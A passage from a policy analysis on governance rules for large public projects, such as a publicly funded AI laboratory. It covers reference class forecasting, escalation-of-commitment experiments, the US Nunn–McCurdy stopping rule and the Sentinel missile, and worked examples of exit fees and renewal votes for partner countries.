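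The oldest of these commitments dates from July 2023, less than three and a half years ago. A strict contract can entrench a project early. Britain tried to leave Concorde within two years of signing the treaty and failed. Without such a contract, jobs, suppliers and reputations usually take longer to become dependent on a project. Stargate's long purchase agreements and the gigafactory contracts, if EuroHPC signs them in 2027, will make it much more expensive for sponsors to change their minds.

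## Tests of rules meant to keep large commitments correctable

The governments behind EFAI and the gigafactories can still decide who will check the estimates, what would end the work and what a departing partner would owe. Other governments have tried such rules on railway and weapons projects, and psychologists have tested some of them in experiments.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting estimates a project's cost from the actual costs of similar finished projects, rather than by adding up the costs of its parts, as planners usually do. Kahneman and Tversky supplied the theory, Flyvbjerg brought it into infrastructure planning, and in 2003 the British government became the first to require the method for large projects. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) describes how planners first choose a class of finished projects large enough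 to be informative and narrow enough to be comparable, then work out the distribution of overruns in that class and decide where the new project belongs in it.

Suppose planners estimate that a railway will cost £1,000 million, and ten comparable railways had overruns of −10, 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 45, 60, 90 and 200%. An uplift of 25%, which makes the budget £1,250 million, would have covered five of the ten. A funder who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget needs an uplift of 60%, which makes the budget £1,600 million. The average overrun is 45%, so a government that builds many such railways should expect to pay about £1,450 million for each.

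Uplifts also make comparisons between projects fairer, as the International Transport Forum (2015) explains. A railway estimated at 100 looks cheaper than a road estimated at 110. Using the average overruns from the 2002 transport study as uplifts (45% for rail and 20% for roads) raises the estimates to 145 for the railway and 132 for the road.

Planners can easily defeat the method if they know what uplift to expect. A planner who expects reviewers to add 60% can submit £625 million for the £1,000 million railway, and the uplift restores the original estimate. *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects* (Flyvbjerg, 2007) quotes a British planner who said that planners often know the real costs but find it hard to pass them on, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Flyvbjerg therefore saw little potential for the method where political pressure was the main cause of low estimates.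 Kahneman told Park that it should work against deliberate errors too, if an independent agency did the checking.

### Results in Britain and Norway

Park examined 39 large British transport projects that the government approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%. A 2002 review for the Treasury had found an average overrun of 38% in 50 earlier public projects.

The difference between these figures probably overstates what the method achieved. The earlier review covered many kinds of public project, while 35 of the 39 later ones were roads, which tend to have small overruns. Projects unfinished in 2019 are missing, and slow projects tend to overrun more. Part of the improvement also comes from measuring overruns against budgets that already included the uplift. If a project costs 138, raising its budget from 100 to 131 cuts the overrun from 38% to 5% without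 saving any money. The funder still learns the likely price before approving the project.

A comparison with 68 American projects planned without reference class forecasting gives a better idea of its effect. The American projects overran by only 7.7% on average, but their budgets were more generous. Planners set them to have a 70% chance of being enough, compared with 50% in Britain. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the American standard, the British projects finished 4.7% under budget on average. That is about 12 percentage points better than the American projects, a much smaller difference than the 33-point fall over time. For roads alone, the difference between the countries was not statistically significant.

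Even in Britain, individual projects remained unpredictable, with one costing 58% less than its budget and another 176% more. Park also measured costs only from the completion of the design, after the stage when most of the increases in Sweden had occurred.

In *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (2019), Tim Themsen traced the cost estimates for a Danish programme to replace railway signals and argued that reference class forecasting had produced an inaccurate figure. One case is weak evidence against a method that is only supposed to be right on average, but a government with a single giant project can't count on errors averaging out across projects.

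Since 2000, Norway has required independent consultants to examine the estimates for large state projects before parliament approves a budget. It later added a review of each project's basic concept. Roughly four-fifths of the early projects stayed within their approved budgets, close to the intended 85%. The review was compulsory for all large projects, so there is no comparison group of unreviewed ones. The concept review may be the more useful of the two for an AI laboratory, because it takes place while ministers can still choose a different option.

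### A reference class for an AI laboratory

No finished project closely resembles a publicly funded frontier AI laboratory. Its planners could split the budget and compare the buildings and equipment with other large computing centres, for which there will soon be plenty of data. They would have to compare the research with other ambitious research programmes, which are few and varied. The final costs of the Manhattan Project, the Webb telescope and the Human Brain Project ranged from half the estimate at approval to five times that estimate. A handful of cases this varied is not enough to calculate a budget with an 80% chance of covering the cost.

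The choice of class could also determine the answer. Adding the average overrun for solar farms raises Juijn and colleagues' figure of €31.5 billion to about €32 billion, while adding the average for IT projects raises it to over €54 billion. A sponsor could argue for solar farms because a computing cluster also consists of thousands of identical units, but a critic could point out that the units have to work together. Someone other than the sponsor should therefore choose the class, before seeing which choice makes the project affordable.

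Forecasts of benefits need the same correction, but few governments have tried it. The British Treasury requires reference class forecasting for both benefits and costs, while the country's transport ministry uses it only for costs. For a laboratory that is worth little below a threshold, overestimating benefits is more dangerous than underestimating costs, and correcting only the cost forecast leaves that error in place.

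### Stopping rules and new decision makers

An accurate budget helps little if the people in charge carry on after exceeding it. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation strategies*, tested several ways to make people stop. Participants put less money into a failing product if they had set minimum targets in advance, or if the researchers made failure less threatening. They also invested less if they expected others to judge how they had made the decision rather than how it turned out.

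Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, could not reproduce the last of these results, although they kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as possible. They ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability, but FORRT still lists the replication as failed. Their experiments tested accountability, so they are not evidence against setting minimum targets.

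In a 1997 experiment by William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin, managers who had set a rule for withdrawing a new product often ignored it when the product failed. Managers who can waive a rule are most likely to want to when it applies, so someone else needs to enforce it.

Giving the whole decision to a new person should remove the need to justify the original choice. *Vicarious entrapment* cites earlier experiments in which people escalated less when they were not personally responsible. In its own experiments, however, new decision makers also escalated if they felt a connection to the person they had replaced.

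When a project changes hands, the new decision-maker's opinion of it may matter more than who started it. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people who had inherited a choice but agreed with it reinvested about as much as people who had made it themselves. Responsibility for the original choice had no further effect after controlling for this preference. A new minister who admires an AI laboratory may therefore be no quicker to close it than the minister who founded it.

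Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, tested a change of decision maker in two experiments, and FORRT classifies their result as mixed. They found no evidence of "temporal stability" in the first experiment, so any benefit may fade, perhaps because the new decision maker soon has their own decisions to defend. The benefit may also be small to begin with, since Dhanda and colleagues found only partial support for Staw's original result on responsibility.

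### The Nunn–McCurdy rule

The United States has a legal stopping rule for expensive weapons. Under the Nunn–McCurdy Act of 1982, the Pentagon must tell Congress when a major weapon's cost per unit, adjusted for inflation, rises too far above its baseline. A breach is "significant" if the cost is at least 15% above the current baseline or 30% above the original one, and "critical" if it is at least 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original.

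Since 2009, the Secretary of Defense has had to end any programme with a critical breach or certify in writing that it should continue. According to *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), by Congress's auditors at GAO, the Secretary must certify that the programme is essential to national security, has no acceptable cheaper alternative and deserves priority over the programmes whose funding will be cut to pay for it. The Secretary must also certify that the new cost estimate is reasonable and that the managers can control the cost. If the programme continues, the Pentagon has to restructure it and withdraw its most recent approval.

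The Pentagon rarely ends a programme this way. *Updates to Selected Analyses from the Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* (Houston, Anton and colleagues, 2021) covers 215 major programmes between 1997 and 2020, of which 65 had a breach and 42 had a critical one. The Pentagon terminated four programmes after declaring a breach, or about one in ten of those with a critical breach. Only one of the four, a military radio, had its breach after the 2009 law made termination the default. Nine other breaches happened because the Pentagon had already decided to end the programme.

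The campaign group POGO counts four terminations among 37 programmes since 2007 (*Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*). But 37 is the number of breaches, and some programmes had more than one. The official list has only three such terminations in that period.

Many of these weapons may have been worth their remaining cost, so a low termination rate does not prove that the reviews were too lenient. The repeat breaches are more worrying. GAO found that 18 of the 47 programmes that breached between 1997 and 2009 had more than one breach, and that the Pentagon recertified 17 of those 18. Reviews also often come late, since nearly 40% of the breaches occurred after the decision to start production, when there were fewer ways to restructure the programme. A critical review can then take 255 days from the first warning to certification, according to the Congressional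 Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*.

The Sentinel nuclear missile is the largest recent test. Its expected cost had risen from $77.7 billion to about $160 billion when the Pentagon declared a critical breach in January 2024, as Losey (2026) reports in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*. That July the Pentagon decided that Sentinel was too important to cancel, but it withdrew the programme's approval for full development and ordered a restructuring. In December 2026 an official expected a new approval soon, according to Wolfe (2026), in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*. The rule produced a serious review, but the department that wanted the missile also decided whether it was essential. Supporters of a national AI laboratory could also argue that it was too important to security to cancel.

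A new baseline can make later overruns look smaller. If the Pentagon adopted $160 billion as Sentinel's new baseline and kept the number of missiles the same, the next critical breach would come at $200 billion, more than two and a half times the first estimate. Before 2006 the Pentagon could avoid a breach by revising the baseline. Congress then added the original baseline as a second test, but it also let 25 programmes replace their original baselines with their current ones. One was the F-22A fighter, whose cost was more than 50% over its original baseline but did not count as a breach, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline*.

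Civilian agencies reset baselines too. In 2008 GAO surveyed major federal IT projects and estimated that 51% of those with a revised baseline had revised it at least twice, and 22% at least three times. A revised baseline helps managers with the remaining work, but funders also need to see the original.

The rule may do more good by discouraging breaches than by ending programmes. Breaches fell from about 5.7 a year between 1997 and 2009 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). Houston and colleagues suggest that better management or more realistic estimates could explain the decline, but the Congressional Research Service also mentions tighter budgets and fewer new programmes, and warns that managers can take steps to avoid reporting a breach.

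A similar rule for an AI laboratory would need a different measure, because cost per unit can mislead even for weapons. When the Pentagon cut an order for small bombs from 24,000 to 12,600, the price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the fixed development costs were spread over fewer bombs, so the total cost per bomb rose by 17% and caused a breach. A laboratory produces no units to count and could stay within budget while its research fails, so its rule would have to cover results as well as total cost.

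### Easy exit and reliable commitment

A rule that makes projects easy to stop can also prevent good ones from starting. A country may refuse to pay for half of a laboratory if its partner could leave at any time, because its half might be worth nothing without the other.

Suppose two countries plan a laboratory that will cost each of them 60, half now and half in three years. The finished laboratory will be worth 100 to each country if the research goes well, which has a 70% chance, and nothing if it goes badly. Both countries will find out which before the second payment. Neither can finish the laboratory alone.

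With no exit clause, each country pays the full 60 whatever it learns and gains 10 on average (0.7 × 100 − 60). If both can leave freely and do so only after bad news, each gains 40 when the research goes well and loses 30 when it goes badly, an average gain of 19. Deciding in two stages therefore raises each country's average gain by 9.

But a country may also leave a successful laboratory, for example because a new government wants the money for something else. If each country has a 25% chance of leaving, the chance that both stay is 56%. The chance that they complete a successful laboratory falls to 39%, and each country loses 2.4 on average. Neither should join on those terms, even though both would gain if they could trust each other to stay. In this example, free exit is better than no exit only if each country's chance of leaving a successful laboratory is below about 10%.

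A fixed withdrawal fee is a compromise. Suppose a country that leaves against its partner's wishes must pay the partner 20, and this cuts the chance of a country leaving for unrelated reasons to 5%. After bad news, the two countries can agree to stop without either owing anything. If one insists on continuing, the other can leave for 20 instead of paying the remaining 30. The fees only move money between the two countries, so they cancel out on average.

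| Exit terms | Average gain for each country |
|---|---|
| No exit | 10 |
| Free exit, used only after bad news | 19 |
| Free exit, with a 25% chance of leaving for unrelated reasons | −2.4 |
| Exit for a fee of 20, with a 5% chance of leaving for unrelated reasons | 14.2 |

The result depends on how much the fee deters unrelated departures, and no experiment or historical record used here measures that. A fee that is too low would not reassure the partner, and one above the remaining cost would trap both countries in a bad project.

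Another advantage of fixing the fee in advance is that each overrun would make leaving more attractive without making it more expensive. Under the Concorde treaty, the damages that Britain feared grew with the cost of finishing the aircraft. If the laboratory's remaining cost doubled from 30 to 60 for each country, damages based on the partner's extra cost would double too, but the fee would still be 20.

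Notice periods protect partners differently, by giving the remaining members time to find a replacement or shrink the project in an orderly way. The WHO had a year to do this before the United States left. But notice periods also oblige a member to keep paying for a project it no longer believes in. A sensible notice period for a laboratory would be about as long as it takes to replace a member's share of the money, rather than lasting until the end of the programme.

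A renewal vote makes closure the default, so a laboratory cannot continue merely because its members fail to agree on closing it. But if renewal has to be unanimous, any member can threaten to end a good project to win concessions, and researchers may leave before each vote. Requiring only a weighted majority reduces this danger. The vote should come after the first stage has produced informative results, and long enough before the money runs out for staff to plan.

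Outside evaluators could help distinguish members who leave over bad results from those who leave over politics. The treaty could waive the fee if evaluators found the laboratory had missed targets its members agreed at the start. The evaluators should not work for the laboratory or for the ministries that championed it, since the Pentagon's record suggests a department seldom ends its own programmes. Some evaluators should be free to move between funders, as programme directors at ARPA-E can, so that their careers do not depend on one laboratory.

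Evaluators make mistakes too. In the two-country example, if they wrongly reported failure in 10% of the cases where the research was going well, and the members always stopped after a report of failure, the average gain would fall from 14.2 to 9.8, slightly worse than with no exit. It would be safer for a report of failure to trigger an early renewal vote, in which members could question the evidence and keep a laboratory that the evaluators had misjudged.
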